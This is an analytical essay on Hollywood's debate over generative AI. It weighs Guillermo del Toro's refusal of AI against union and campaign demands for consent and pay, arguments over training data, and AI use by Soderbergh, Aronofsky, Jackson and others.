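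In *Artistic Crimes* (1979), an essay on forgery, the philosopher Denis Dutton argued that how a work was made should matter because every work of art is partly a performance, the end result of something a person did, and people judge it as an achievement. A listener dazzled by a pianist's speed is entitled to feel cheated on learning that an engineer sped up the recording, even though the sound is the same. Similarly, someone who admires a film's miniatures may reasonably admire them less after learning that a program generated them.

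This gives del Toro a reason, which his own test does not, to prefer handmade work even when generated work looks identical and produces the same tears. But by the same reasoning, a person who spends her savings on an AI film about her dead mother has also risked and achieved something, though not the same thing as someone who builds a set. And if a work's value lies in how people made it, viewers can appreciate it properly only when someone tells them truthfully how it was made.

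### Effort and accident

Del Toro thinks viewers can often recognise effort in a film without being told about it. "I think people intrinsically know when you've made an effort," he told AP in Cannes shortly before the screening, in *20 years after a 22-minute ovation, Guillermo del Toro and ‘Pan’s Labyrinth’*. He said people go to the cinema to see a world they don't recognise, and can sense when someone has made an unfamiliar design by hand. He found "virtual filmmaking" less interesting because "you're not courting an accident". Virtual filmmaking is a wider category than generative AI, since it can include working in virtual sets that artists have built.

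On Reddit, del Toro wrote that 30 per cent of a great image happens by accident, such as when a drop of water hits the lens or the camera shakes. He had asked the director Christopher Nolan how he filmed Matt Damon floating in a stormy sea for *The Odyssey*, and Nolan said he had put Damon in an actual storm. The best accidents, del Toro wrote, are "things you don't court". This is consistent with the AP interview, despite seeming to contradict it, because Nolan chose to film in a storm even though he couldn't control each wave.

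His other example undermines his argument. In the 1990s James Cameron showed him a scene from *Terminator 2* in which Robert Patrick, in the back of a car, breaks the window with his arm. Cameron pointed out the lens flares, the streaks caused by bright light, and said his crew had added them because audiences believe an image is real if it contains an accident. Del Toro agreed and concluded that accidents are vital. But the flares were added deliberately, so viewers were responding to a fake accident. If a crew could make one convincing in 1991, a program trained on millions of flared and shaky shots can presumably do so too.

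The forest in *Pan's Labyrinth* raises a similar difficulty for del Toro's claim that people can sense effort intrinsically. It looks damp and green because the crew irrigated it for months, and del Toro told AP, "Every fern we planted." Most viewers surely think the forest is naturally green, as the crew intended. Some effort is visible, as in the Pale Man's sagging skin, but much of film craft consists of hiding effort, and nobody can sense that hidden effort intrinsically. Experiments on whether people can tell AI work from human work test his claim directly, and in one discouraging result, poetry readers scored at chance.

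The idea of accident still has some merit if it applies to making the work rather than viewing it. Image generators also produce things nobody planned, such as hands with six fingers. But the extra finger comes from the program's learned patterns, while a wave that knocks Damon sideways comes from the sea. A director can learn something new about water from the wave, and he may change the scene because of it. The argument is therefore stronger when it returns to discovery.

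### The computers in his own films

Ruimy thinks AI could almost have made del Toro's films and finds his rejection of it ironic. Ruimy advises him to spend less time hating AI and more time letting imperfection show. Del Toro would agree about the value of imperfection. He said "I fucking hate perfection" in 2023, according to Euronews.

The charge that del Toro is hypocritical for using digital effects mostly fails. He objects to AI because, in his view, nobody decides how its creations should look and move, as people did for each digital creature in *Frankenstein*. He has shot on digital cameras since *Pacific Rim* and treats digital artists as colleagues. DNEG's *Guillermo del Toro inspires our crews in London!* (2025) describes his visit to the effects company's London studio in late 2025, when he spent most of the session answering crews' questions about *Frankenstein*. Many beginners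 have also served apprenticeships in CGI.

But CGI makes his line harder to draw. An artist making a digital animal sets the length and stiffness of its fur rather than placing each hair, a program works out how the fur moves, and the artist corrects what looks wrong. So software already determines thousands of small details, and the share left to people varies from shot to shot. Generative AI goes much further, and it fills in details from patterns in other people's pictures instead of rules about how fur behaves, but there is no clear point where human decisions stop. CGI also weakens his point about accident, since a CGI storm, like an AI-generated one, contains no real water.

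Del Toro is tolerant of other directors' methods. On Reddit he said that each director is "waging a battle for something", and that he found this beautiful. Nolan fights for film stock and IMAX cameras, del Toro for puppets and make-up, and others for digital cinema. An AI film-maker might reasonably claim to have a battle too, particularly one who can't afford the alternatives, as Ruimy says of Roger Avary. Del Toro can't reject that claim by appealing to taste or the purity of old tools, because he has already accepted other directors' choices. He can argue that replacing trainees with software stops people from learning, whereas shooting digitally doesn't stop anyone else from learning to shoot on film. This point about apprenticeship supports his position better than the Pale Man story does.

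### Others who refuse

Two days after del Toro's screening, the actor and writer Seth Rogen was in Cannes with *Tangles*, a hand-drawn animated film about a woman whose mother develops Alzheimer's disease. The video outlet Brut asked him about AI. TheWrap's *Seth Rogen Blasts ‘Stupid Dog S–t’ AI Films* (2026) quotes him saying that anyone whose instinct is to use AI and skip the process shouldn't be a writer, "Because you're not writing." He was just as harsh about online videos that announce the end of Hollywood.

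Rogen's argument is simpler than any of del Toro's. Writing is an activity, and someone who has a program do it isn't writing, however good the script is. This is true almost by definition, so it proves little about scripts. A producer who wants a usable script may not care whether anybody wrote it. Rogen's other reason is more personal and harder to answer. "The idea of a tool that makes me write less is not appealing," he said, because he likes writing. Saving him time on something he enjoys is no benefit to him. Sarah Leavitt, who wrote the memoir behind *Tangles* and teaches creative writing, came closer to del Toro. *Seth Rogen Slams AI in Screenwriting* (2026) reports her view that AI can't replicate the process of figuring out a story.

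Musicians describe the same kind of process. In *Heavy Mettle*, keyboard player Subir Malik told Raj that Parikrama, a Delhi rock band that turned 35 in June 2026, starts with riffs and ideas and works on them without planning to make a song metal, rock or country. Malik was explaining how the band writes, which doesn't by itself mean he rejects AI.

An artist can value an unpredictable creative process and still accept AI tools. The Indian electronic musician Nucleya also says that ideas can come from anywhere, including the shower, and treats that unpredictability as part of his process. The Nod (2026) reports that he is open to AI music programs such as Suno, which he sees as one more step in how music has always evolved.

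## The argument that AI needs artists' consent

Most unions and artists' campaigns, unlike del Toro, would accept generative AI if the companies that build and use it asked artists for permission, paid them and were open about what they had done. Del Toro's own union, the Directors Guild of America, takes this position. Lindsay (2026) reports in *Christopher Nolan Previews DGA's Next Phase of AI Protections* that the guild's president, Christopher Nolan, in November 2026 praised the "excellent language and guardrails" on AI that the guild had negotiated with the studios.

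The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of more than 40 unions, trade associations and other groups, took a similar view at its launch in March 2023. RIAA's *Human Artistry Campaign Launches, Announces AI Principles* (2023), a press release from the American record companies' trade body, lists the coalition's seven principles. In the first, the coalition places AI in a long line of musical technology that includes piano rolls, guitar pedals and drum machines. The second, that only humans can create works with the meaning that comes from lived experience, is close to del Toro's view. But the coalition asked for licences rather than concluding that artists should refuse AI.

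### Three separate demands

The coalition wants AI companies to get permission for every copyrighted work they use as training data, including works already used to train older systems that the companies build on. Ware (2025) reports that organisations representing more than 100,000 artists, illustrators and photographers called for both licences and settlements for past use.

The coalition also asks for consent and payment "for specific uses" of digital replicas, which are computer-made copies of a real person's face, body or voice. Under that demand, an actor who lets a studio copy her face for one dangerous stunt hasn't agreed to its use in the sequel. SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, wants protection for dead performers too. Its vice-president Jodi Long told a California hearing that people should be free to die without fear of becoming "someone else's unpaid digital puppet". Paying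 the family would meet only part of that objection, because the performer would still have no control over the replica.

The campaigns also ask for credit and disclosure, meaning records of the material used to train a system and labels on its output. SAG-AFTRA backed a California bill that would make developers list the copyrighted works they trained on. Disclosure is partly a way to enforce the demand about training data, because an illustrator can't seek payment from a company if she can't find out whether it used her pictures.

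Campaigners usually make these demands together, but a company can meet one and ignore the rest. A studio could get an actor's signature for a replica and then make it with software trained on unlicensed films. A developer could license every film it used, and a customer could still put an actor's face into an advertisement without asking. A label on that advertisement would inform viewers without paying anyone. The demands also give power to different people. Performers decide how their own faces are used, but copyright owners, which in film and music are often companies, decide about training.

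### The strikes of 2023

The Writers Guild of America went on strike in May 2023, and the actors joined in July. Pay from streaming was a major issue for both. AI was a newer worry for the writers, since OpenAI had released ChatGPT only five months before their strike.

In the list of proposals it published at the time, the guild asked that AI not write or rewrite scripts, that studios not treat AI text as source material, and that nobody train AI on its members' work. The source material proposal was mostly about money. A writer usually earns less for rewriting an existing script than for writing a new one, so a studio could generate a bad first draft with AI and pay a writer less to fix it. The studios rejected the proposals and offered annual meetings about new technology instead. That offer probably did a lot to make AI central to the dispute, because writers could reasonably suspect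 that studios wanted to remain free to use it.

The actors asked for consent and pay when studios made or used digital replicas. Their chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, said the studios had proposed to scan background actors, pay them for one day and use the scans forever. The studios denied this and said their proposal covered only the film they had hired the actor for. Whoever was right, the story made the danger much clearer to people than a dispute about source material did. According to NDTV, AI protections eventually became a central demand of both unions.

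The actors asked for a consent requirement from the start. The writers' opening proposal was closer to del Toro's position, because it would have barred AI from writing scripts even if every writer in the training data had agreed.

### The campaigns and del Toro's signature

In January 2026 the Human Artistry Campaign launched "Stealing Isn't Innovation". TheWrap's *Scarlett Johansson, Cate Blanchett Among 800 Creatives Condemning Big Tech* reports that 700 people signed at first and that the number soon passed 800. The signatories accused big technology companies of using American creators' work without permission, which they called "theft – plain and simple". They also acknowledged that some AI companies had obtained material ethically, and said that "it is possible to have it all", meaning both fast-developing AI and respect for creators' rights.

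*“Stealing Isn’t Innovation” campaign launches* (2026), in Allegro, the magazine of New York's musicians' union, reports that the organisers want licences that define and pay for authorised uses, and a right for creators to opt out of training. An opt-out seems unnecessary if companies must ask first, though it makes more sense for an artist whose publisher or record label has already licensed a whole catalogue. The organisers also argue that AI companies need a steady supply of new human work, because systems trained on their own output get worse. This is a shrewd argument to put to a technology company, but it is based on artists' role as suppliers of raw material, which is very different from del Toro's sacred pact between man and image.

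NDTV wrote that Cate Blanchett, Ben Stiller and Mark Ruffalo had backed a campaign "earlier this year" against the unlicensed use of creative work. Blanchett signed the January statement, but TheWrap names neither Stiller nor Ruffalo among the statement's supporters. NDTV may have meant an older letter that all three signed, *Copyright Protection Guardrails Against OpenAI and Google*, which Hollywood figures sent to the White House in March 2025. They objected to the two companies' requests for freer use of copyrighted material in training.

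Del Toro is the second signatory listed on the 2025 letter, just below the director Lilly Wachowski. The A.V. Club's *Hundreds of entertainers sign open letter calling for AI copyright protection* also names him. The signatories asked the government to keep copyright law as it was, not to ban or even slow generative AI. They said AI companies could get what they wanted by "negotiating appropriate licenses with copyright holders". Del Toro says he would rather die than use generative AI, but several of his fellow signatories work for Moonvalley, which sells a generative video system and says it trained it on licensed footage. Such a company gains when the law makes its rivals pay for their footage.

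Del Toro also supports the Creators Coalition on AI, whose founders include the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt and Daniel Kwan and Jonathan Wang, the co-director and a producer of *Everything Everywhere All at Once*. The Decoder's *Oscar winners and Hollywood A-listers launch coalition to set AI rules* lists del Toro, Blanchett and Ruffalo among the signatories. PetaPixel's *Creators Coalition Will Face Down the Threat From Generative AI* (2026) reports that 18 people formed the group and more than 500 had signed by its launch. The coalition wants consent and pay for training data, protection for jobs, safeguards against deepfakes, and human creativity kept at the centre of the work. The last aim is close to del Toro's but is also the vaguest. Gordon-Levitt said the threat comes "not from generative AI as a technology" but from the unethical business practices of many big AI companies. downthetubes'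 *Creators Coalition on AI gathers steam* reports that the organisers also recognise AI's "immense business potential".

TheWrap does not mention del Toro among the supporters of the January 2026 statement, although it names only a few of the 800. His signatures elsewhere show that he accepts the argument for consent, but he may not think consent is enough. He could want AI companies to pay for the films they use and still think that nobody should make films with AI.

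Musicians have faced the harder problem of deciding whose consent counts. In October 2026 the American Federation of Musicians (AFM), the union for players in the United States and Canada, started a petition for consent, credit and compensation. Its campaign page, *Human Made Human Paid*, has the slogan "If AI learns, we should earn!" and states, "We are not here to fight technology". The supporters featured on the page are musicians, including Ron Carter and Samara Joy, and del Toro is not among them.

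The union's immediate opponents are record labels. The union was about to resume contract talks with Universal, Sony, Warner and Disney's Hollywood Records, and had already sued Universal and two Warner labels, alleging that they licensed recordings to the AI music companies Suno and Udio without compensating the musicians. The Trichordist's *Human Made, Human Paid* (2026) asks whether owning a recording gives a label the authority to license the human performances in it. The union and the labels' trade body had both joined the Human Artistry Campaign in 2023, when its principles gave control to "creators and copyright owners". Both could accept that phrase while they were complaining about technology companies, but once those companies started paying, the union and the labels had to work out which of them had the right to consent.

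### Spielberg and Cameron

Steven Spielberg and James Cameron also accept some AI, but on different conditions. NDTV quotes Spielberg as saying, "I am not for AI if it replaces a creative individual." That objection doesn't depend on whether the artist consented. Spielberg would presumably still object if a studio paid a storyboard artist generously for her drawings, trained a program on them with her agreement and then stopped hiring her.

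Cameron used the word "horrifying" for performances that a program generates from a written description, with no actor involved. But he is much more relaxed about other uses of AI. He joined the board of Stability AI, which makes an image generator, in September 2024, and he has said he hopes AI will make effects-heavy films cheaper by helping artists work faster. He also doubts that training needs permission, so he disagrees with the campaigns on their most common demand.

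### Scott Mann's pin

Scott Mann of Flawless wore a pin with del Toro's two words on it at Cannes in 2026, although he was there to promote AI software. The tools he showed are meant to help actors and film-makers prevent the use of their likeness without consent. He told TheWrap that people in film should unite behind good uses of AI and "fight the wrong stuff".

Mann, whose pin about AI had the word "fuck" on it, had earlier used AI to remove that word from a film. He directed the 2022 thriller *Fall*, about two women stuck on top of a very tall radio tower, who swear a lot. To get a rating that let in younger audiences, the actors recorded milder words and his company's software altered their mouths to match.

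Mann isn't necessarily a hypocrite, because by "AI" on the pin he seems to mean systems that take people's work or likeness without asking. The actors in *Fall* had given the performances and re-recorded the lines, and his new tools are supposed to make such agreement routine. He compared the technology to the Force in *Star Wars*, with a good side and a dark side, and said, "Assistive AI is safe and everyone is using it." That is too generous, because a program that can change one word an actor says can also change a whole speech. Only the actor's agreement makes such changes safe, and Mann's company sells tools to manage that agreement.

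Del Toro would probably like the pin more than the software. He told D'Alessandro that tools advance, so he might accept lip-matching for a dubbed film. But he banned AI even from the 3D version of *Pan's Labyrinth*, where no actor's consent was at stake. Someone who wants better contracts can evidently say the same two words as someone who wants a different way of working.

### Whether learning needs permission

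On a podcast with Meta's chief technology officer in April 2025, Cameron argued against requiring permission for AI training. He said that people are themselves models trained on everything they have seen. Because nobody can control what a screenwriter watches, he argued, the legal test should be whether the finished script is too close to someone else's. Cameron sits on Stability AI's board, so he has an interest in the outcome, but his argument still deserves a reply.

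Del Toro's own career supports the argument that AI companies don't need artists' consent. He learned from Arthur Rackham and Edmund Dulac, and removed the Pale Man's face partly because of the poster for *Phantasm*, without needing a licence for any of this. A company might ask why it needs one to train a program on the same poster.

One reply is that engineers have to copy pictures before a system can learn from them, while a person who looks at a poster makes no copy. American courts have yet to settle whether this copying is fair use, and Cooke (2026) writes in *Music industry intervenes in Open AI’s big legal battle with newspapers* that all the US music industry's copyright lawsuits against AI companies depend on the question. But the reply sounds like a technicality, since few artists would feel better if a company found a way to train without copying.

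The better reply is about scale. An illustrator who spends ten years learning from Rackham becomes one more illustrator, while a company that trains a system on his work can supply millions of customers at once. A rule that works for students may therefore be a bad one for companies, even if their systems learn in a similar way. Tift Merritt, a singer who helped organise the January campaign, told WBUR (2026) that musicians' intellectual property "has been consumed in order to replace us". A licence would deal only with the consumption, because a system whose makers paid for every song could replace her just as well.

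Copyright may also be a poor way to require artists' consent. *ARTificial*, an article in the Yale Law Journal, argues that copyright was originally meant to promote science and the arts, but that its expansion has often limited access to knowledge. Campaigners can reduce this risk by asking for a rule that covers only machine training. They should then be careful with the word "theft", because a definition that included being influenced by a work would also apply to del Toro.

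### Whether anyone could license so much

AI companies have argued that asking everyone for permission is impossible. Berger (2024) quotes David Holz, the founder of the image company Midjourney, admitting that it had not asked artists' permission. He said nobody could realistically trace the origins of a hundred million pictures. Engadget's *A-List creatives sign up to fight AI* cites OpenAI's argument that training without copyrighted material is "impossible" because copyright covers nearly every kind of human expression.

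Holz's point is true of pictures collected from all over the internet, but it doesn't show that a company must collect them that way. The organisers of "Stealing Isn't Innovation" reply that AI companies have already signed many licences, and Music Business Worldwide reports that WPI Economics counted 274 commercial agreements across the creative sectors as of 2026. These agreements show that licensing is possible. They are much weaker evidence that companies could license work from every illustrator with a small website, because a company can reach thousands of works with one call to a large publisher but only a few by calling an illustrator.

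Music licensing offers a partial solution. Collecting societies such as ASCAP, which belongs to the Human Artistry Campaign, have long sold radio stations and bars a single licence for huge numbers of songs and shared the money among songwriters. Societies for illustrators or photographers could sell similar licences for AI training. But songwriters don't approve each bar that plays their songs. A licence broad enough to solve Holz's problem would pay many more artists but give each of them less say, so the campaigns may have to choose between getting nearly every artist paid and letting each one refuse.

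### Consent from people who can't refuse

Consent also means little when an artist can't afford to refuse. AXS TV, covering a June 2026 letter from 31 music groups, reports that artists are finding AI clauses presented as a standard condition of new contracts. A 19-year-old singer with only one offer will probably sign, and the label can then truthfully say that she agreed.

The groups behind the letter want meaningful consent before any use and reject default opt-ins, which count silence as agreement. David Martin, of the Featured Artists Coalition, told The Line of Best Fit that artists must also control "whether they even want to licence those rights in the first place". The record companies' international body replied that its members are leading the fight for artists' rights and have sued infringers and developed new licences. That may be true, but it doesn't address the complaint about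 the companies' own contracts.

Separate agreement for each use would help, particularly if an artist could refuse the AI clause and keep the rest of the contract. Even then, an unknown actor who turns down a scan may lose the part to one who accepts, so the demand for consent makes most sense coming from a union. If every actor has the same minimum protection, a studio can't avoid it by hiring the most desperate one. Collective bargaining doesn't make consent perfectly free, but it protects actors better than a tick-box form does.

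### A licensed monster

Suppose a company met all three demands: it licensed every picture, paid every artist, published a list of the works used, labelled the results, and showed no performer's face without her agreement. A director could still use AI to get an adequate monster in a morning. The director would then have little reason to keep working on it, and no trainee would sculpt it. The licence money would go to artists whose work already exists. It could pay for someone's training, but the demands don't require this.

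A consent requirement would still help del Toro. He can now refuse to use generative AI, but he can't easily stop others from training it on his monsters. Since he owns *Pan's Labyrinth*, the requirement would let him keep that film out of training data. But Netflix paid for *Frankenstein* and would presumably make that decision, so AI could legally be trained on the film over his objections.

Another group in Hollywood has tried to judge AI by how people use it. In August 2026, film-makers and technologists whom the producer Kathleen Kennedy had helped to bring together published a proposal after nearly three years of private meetings. Rushfield (2026), in *First Look*, describes its category of "Human Generative Workflows", in which generative technology stays under detailed human creative control. Del Toro complains that nobody decides what a generated image looks like, and this category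 comes closer than any licence to addressing that. But he also values accidents, which nobody controls. And one experienced artist with such detailed control might not need an apprentice.

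## The argument that AI is another film-making tool

Film-makers who use generative AI tend to think del Toro is wrong to see it as a rival rather than a tool. They argue that films have always depended on machines and that a person still decides what ends up on the screen. Some add that AI makes film-making possible for people who could never afford traditional methods, an argument that a famous director can't easily dismiss.

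### A special effect

At Cannes, the day after del Toro's screening, Peter Jackson, who directed *The Lord of the Rings*, called AI a special effect. DW reports that he also called it "just a tool like any other". He said some people would make great movies with it and other films "will be crap".

This point is hard to dispute, though it is limited. People don't condemn cameras just because most home videos are dull. If Jackson is right, critics should wait for a film and judge that, and del Toro's two-word condemnation of AI is about as useful as condemning cameras.

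Jackson sees no problem with an AI duplicate of an actor "as long as you've licensed the rights off the person", but he objects when people's likenesses are "stolen and usurped" (Winter Is Coming, 2026). According to Lokmat Times' *It's no different from other special effects*, he also said that AI is "going to destroy the world", apparently meaning its effects outside the cinema. So he is closer to the unions than the short quotation suggests, but his condition would not require paying the artists whose pictures trained the system.

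Jackson was also worried about Andy Serkis, who played Gollum through motion capture, in which computers record an actor's movements and artists apply them to a digital character. Jackson thinks the argument over AI is part of the reason Serkis will never win awards for the role. But it can't explain why Oscar voters ignored Serkis's Gollum in the early 2000s, when no one could have mistaken it for AI-generated work. The worry is reasonable for the future, but odd coming from Jackson, who sees AI as no different from other effects. If he were right, Serkis would lose nothing when voters confused motion capture with AI.

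Other directors have taken similar positions. AP's *Tool or threat?* (2026) quotes James Gray, who was at Cannes with *Paper Tiger*, as saying that AI can sometimes be "a very helpful tool". He didn't expect it to come close to the human soul even in his children's lifetimes, and he recommended reading Tolstoy. In November David Fincher defended the digital alterations he had made with AI in *Cliff Booth*, and The Playlist's *David Fincher Says A.I. Isn’t “Hurting Cinema”* (2026) reports that he couldn't see why people were so upset. AI is easiest to call an effect when it is used to alter a shot, because the rest of the film exists without it.

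### Soderbergh and John Lennon

Steven Soderbergh's *John Lennon: The Last Interview* is a better test, because he has explained in detail what he did. The documentary, which premiered at Cannes on 16 May, uses a radio interview that Lennon and Yoko Ono gave at home in New York on 8 December 1980, hours before a gunman killed him. The recording had good sound but no pictures. Soderbergh and his co-editor, Nancy Main, cut 165 minutes of talk to fit a 97-minute film and covered most of it with more than 1,000 photographs and clips.

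The filmmakers had nothing to show when the couple became philosophical. Soderbergh put off that problem until he "ran out of time and money", as he told AP in *Steven Soderbergh uses AI in documentary about John Lennon at Cannes* (2026). In Newswav's *John Lennon documentary director Steven Soderbergh defends using AI-generated scenes in film*, he recalls that Meta, the festival's new sponsor, offered to provide the technology and finish the film if he agreed to be "a test case".

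About a tenth of the finished film is AI imagery. PetaPixel's *Steven Soderbergh Confirms Use of AI Images* (2026) quotes Soderbergh as saying it comes to ten minutes in "little pockets". Circles of light appear from nowhere. A black rose turns into a pattern in the style of Busby Berkeley, the 1930s choreographer who filmed dancers from above, and then into a red rose. In other sequences, lovers caress on one side of a split screen while paint mixes on the other, and babies in 1960s clothes cry.

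None of the AI video in Soderbergh's John Lennon documentary imitates Lennon. Soderbergh complained that people had assumed he would try to bring the singer back to life, and MusicRadar quotes his reply, "have we met?" He distinguishes between using AI to fool people and using it where "it's obvious that it is AI", as quoted in Creative Bloq's *New John Lennon documentary will be a controversial test for AI video*. He says the second use does the same job as CGI or any other non-photographic technique. He also asked Lennon's son Sean, who thought his father would have wanted to engage with the technology, though neither Sean nor anyone else can do more than guess.

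Soderbergh's rule is that AI "has to be necessary", meaning the only way, or truly the best way, to get what he wants to see. His own film passes this test less clearly than he thinks. TheWrap's *‘John Lennon’* (2026), a mostly friendly review, compares its AI sequences to the handmade animation in the 1968 Beatles film *Yellow Submarine*. Animators could presumably have drawn the roses too. Soderbergh says that conventional effects would have cost too much, and he may well be right, but The Next Web's *Soderbergh used Meta’s AI in his Lennon documentary* reports that Meta supplied money as well as software. He needed a backer, and Meta wanted a test case. With the same money and no conditions, he might have hired animators for ten minutes of film.

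Soderbergh has a stronger defence in the way he worked. He found it hard to describe the images he wanted, and he liked having "something in front of me quickly that I could respond to", rather than typing a sentence and accepting the first result. That sounds much like the back-and-forth that del Toro values. Soderbergh also worked with the program through other people, and admits that he wasn't very articulate with them. He says the technology "desperately requires very close human supervision".

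Most critics disliked the result anyway. AP's interviewer reported that they "overwhelmingly slammed" the AI parts and found them "fairly banal". *John Lennon*, a review on RogerEbert.com, is harsher and criticizes the images of a baby in a misty hallway and a caveman winking by a fire. The Next Web reports that Variety thought the AI sections were the weakest part of an otherwise immersive film. TheWrap's reviewer, however, thought they contributed to its style. Using animators instead would not have addressed the broader criticism in The Film Verdict's *John Lennon* that the documentary has "no pressing reason to exist" except to add to the Beatles nostalgia business.

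These reviews are weak evidence about AI in general. Soderbergh had announced his use of AI months before, so the critics knew which minutes used it and may have judged them more harshly. But the word "banal" fits del Toro's claim that AI gets an artist to the middle very fast.

Soderbergh deserves more credit for his openness than for the images. He says he owes people "total transparency" about his methods and calls himself his own whistle-blower, though silence would have been safer. PetaPixel notes that *The Brutalist* drew criticism for using AI to improve Adrien Brody's Hungarian accent, and that some commentators thought this had hurt its Oscar chances. It also quotes Janice Min, a former editor of The Hollywood Reporter: "Everyone's lying just a little bit." If directors get abuse for disclosing their use of AI while those who keep quiet win awards, few will follow Soderbergh's example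 unless someone makes them. His transparency also covers only how he used the software. Viewers learn that Meta's program made the rose, but not whose pictures it learned from or whether anyone paid for them.

His principles will be harder to apply to his next film, a drama set during the Spanish-American War of 1898, with the actor Wagner Moura, in which he plans to use "a lot of AI". Nobody could mistake a dancing rose for a photograph, but a war film is normally meant to make its audience believe in the ships and soldiers. If he uses AI for those, he will no longer be able to say that its use is obvious. He concedes that he doesn't yet know where he would draw the line.

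### Aronofsky's soup

Soderbergh told AP in May that nobody with much creative credibility had yet gone "full-metal AI". Darren Aronofsky, the director of *Black Swan* and *The Wrestler*, arguably had in January. He had founded an AI studio called Primordial Soup in May 2025 and partnered with Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, to produce short films. The studio's unofficial motto is "Make soup not slop", "slop" being the usual insult for careless AI material.

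Its best-known work is *On This Day… 1776*, a year-long series of online videos about the American Revolution, made with Time Studios and the software company Salesforce. Each episode lasts under five minutes and dramatises an event from the same date 250 years earlier. In the first, George III declares the colonies to be in rebellion and George Washington decides to fly a new flag. The pictures are AI-generated, with voices by actors from the performers' union. Ars Technica's *Why Darren Aronofsky thought an AI-generated historical docudrama was a good idea* (2026) quotes Ben Bitonti, the president of Time Studios, calling the series "artist-led" and "not replacing craft but expanding what’s possible".

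Critics panned the series. Kotaku treated it as a test of whether a great director could use the technology for his own ends and said it "fails spectacularly". Futurism's *Slop Begets Slop* quotes Angie Han of The Hollywood Reporter, who wrote "slop is slop, no matter how it’s gussied up". The New Republic's *The Revolutionary Crappiness of Darren Aronofsky’s On This Day … 1776* notes that the project looks strange beside Aronofsky's early films, which he mostly shot on grainy 16mm.

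This counts against Jackson's view that the result depends on the user. Aronofsky is a very good user and had Google's help, but his talent wasn't enough. Perhaps he supervised loosely, since he produced the series rather than making every frame himself, or perhaps the programs of early 2026 weren't good enough for close-ups of characters talking.

Another film about Washington, Jon Erwin's biopic *Young Washington*, did better when Angel Studios released it in July 2026. In *Darren Aronofsky's Company That Makes Very Bad AI Movies*, Pearl (2026) writes that it "pains" him to admit that the film became a modest hit and that its many AI effects drew little attention. "Special effect" is a fair name for AI in *Young Washington*, where it made only part of the film, but an odd one in Aronofsky's series, where it made everything the viewer sees.

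Aronofsky made his own case at the "AI for Talent Summit", held by the Cannes film market. Netflix Junkie's *Cannes Film Market Is Betting Big on AI* reports that the market's director, Guillaume Esmiol, chose that name to present AI as "enhancing creativity" rather than replacing it, so the summit was not a neutral setting for the debate. According to TheWrap, Aronofsky dismissed the idea that AI would replace him. He compared himself to a dancer and said storytelling was his art. He thought people would never lose the ability to tell stories, and that AI might make storytelling easier.

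Darren Aronofsky is surely right that no program can stop him telling stories. But he needs designers, painters and costume makers to tell them on film, and AI offers him a substitute for those people. A director already works by asking for things and choosing among the results, so a program that responds to requests feels like a tool to him. The same program competes with a matte painter, because it can make the distant castles and skies that she is paid to paint behind the actors.

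Soderbergh partly concedes this when he says he will have a different relationship with AI than a writer, an actor or a costume designer. Del Toro is also a director, but he spent his first decade in the industry making monsters, which may be one reason he sees AI from a craftsperson's point of view.

Aronofsky also makes a less familiar argument, that film-makers are competing with memes for attention. The A.V. Club's *Darren Aronofsky calls AI tools "the new front in the war"* reports that in August 2025 he said film-makers are "in a war with meme culture" and that people's attention has moved away from stories. If films cost less to make, more of them might compete, though his own contribution so far is a set of very short online videos. The same programs also make memes cheaper to produce, and memes need much less supervision.

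Investors seem less worried than reviewers. Gonzalez (2026) reports in *Darren Aronofsky’s AI-Driven Studio Primordial Soup Seeks $15 Million* that by July the company had sold just over $11 million of the shares it was offering. Pearl suspects that much of the appeal is Aronofsky's name, because technology companies want a famous partner. The studio also plans to make branded films for advertisers.

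### Demi Moore expects to lose

Demi Moore's position differed from that of the adopters, with whom commentators often group her. At the Cannes jury's press conference on 12 May, a reporter from Variety asked her what AI was doing to the film business and whether people were doing enough to regulate it. "Against-ness breeds against-ness," she said. She added that AI is here, that fighting it means fighting a battle "that we will lose", and that finding ways to work with it is "a more valuable path". She was inclined to say that artists are "probably not" protecting themselves enough.

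Her only praise of AI was that there are "beautiful aspects of being able to utilize it". She then said there was nothing to fear because true art comes from the soul, and technology can never recreate that.

TheWrap's *Demi Moore Thinks Hollywood Must Find Ways to Work With AI* (2026) makes Moore's argument look stranger than it was. It places her warning about artists "censoring ourselves" directly after her doubts about protection, as if limits on AI were a kind of censorship. *Demi Moore sparks 'fascist propaganda' backlash at Cannes* (Giang-Paunon, 2026) reports that the warning answered another question, about whether political opinions could hurt films at the festival. The Festival de Cannes summary softened her argument by saying that fighting AI "totally" is "probably" a lost cause, when she had used neither qualification.

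The backlash came mostly from social media. Giang-Paunon quotes one user who called the remarks "fascist propaganda" and another who thought Moore sounded "like an investor not an artist". Neither description fits. Investors don't usually say that artists lack protection, or that the product can never do the important part of the job. A third critic complained that people like Moore never argue that AI is good, only that it is inevitable. That complaint does match something she said, because her reason for working with AI was that resistance would fail. Her supporters mostly repeated the point about inevitability. All the users quoted were anonymous, and half a dozen posts can't show how many people were angry.

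Moore's argument depends on what she meant by fighting. She is probably right if she meant making generative AI disappear, though few of its opponents expect that. But if she meant resisting the terms on which studios use it, the 2023 strikes are a counterexample, because the unions won rules on its use. "AI is here" doesn't settle who has to consent, who gets paid or which jobs it may do. Her reassurance that machines can't make true art also doesn't mean actors have nothing to fear, because studios may be content with something less.

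No Film School's *Demi Moore and Paul Laverty Clash Over AI at Cannes* reports that Laverty, a screenwriter on the same jury, asked who owns the AI companies, a question Moore had left out. He also attacked "tech-bro billionaires" and said people must demand that AI be more transparent and democratic. His position is compatible with Moore's advice to work with the technology, but that advice is much harder to follow when a handful of companies decide what technology is available.

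Moore and del Toro agree on more than the coverage suggests. Both say art comes from the soul, and neither promised victory; del Toro asked people only to leave a mark. But Moore thinks a losing battle is a reason to stop fighting, and del Toro disagrees.

### Who can afford to refuse

The argument that AI gives more people access to film-making is more uncomfortable for del Toro. Roger Avary, who shared an Oscar for writing *Pulp Fiction*, has turned to AI because he can't raise the $100 million budgets that Ruimy holds against del Toro. A director with that much money can insist on real miniatures, but directors without it may be unable to make fantasy films if they have to do the same.

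The Indian director Shekhar Kapur, best known abroad for *Elizabeth* (1998), has gone further. NDTV reports that he is making *Warlord*, a science-fiction series built from the start with generative AI, and wants to let other creators use its production assets. He also plans to open an AI film school with the composer A.R. Rahman in Dharavi, a huge slum in Mumbai. He has used ChatGPT to try out script ideas for a possible sequel to *Masoom*, his first film. Kapur says AI can't replicate human intuition, but he predicts that digital actors will become mainstream and may replace human stars. The technology that helps young directors enter the industry could therefore make it harder for young actors to find work.

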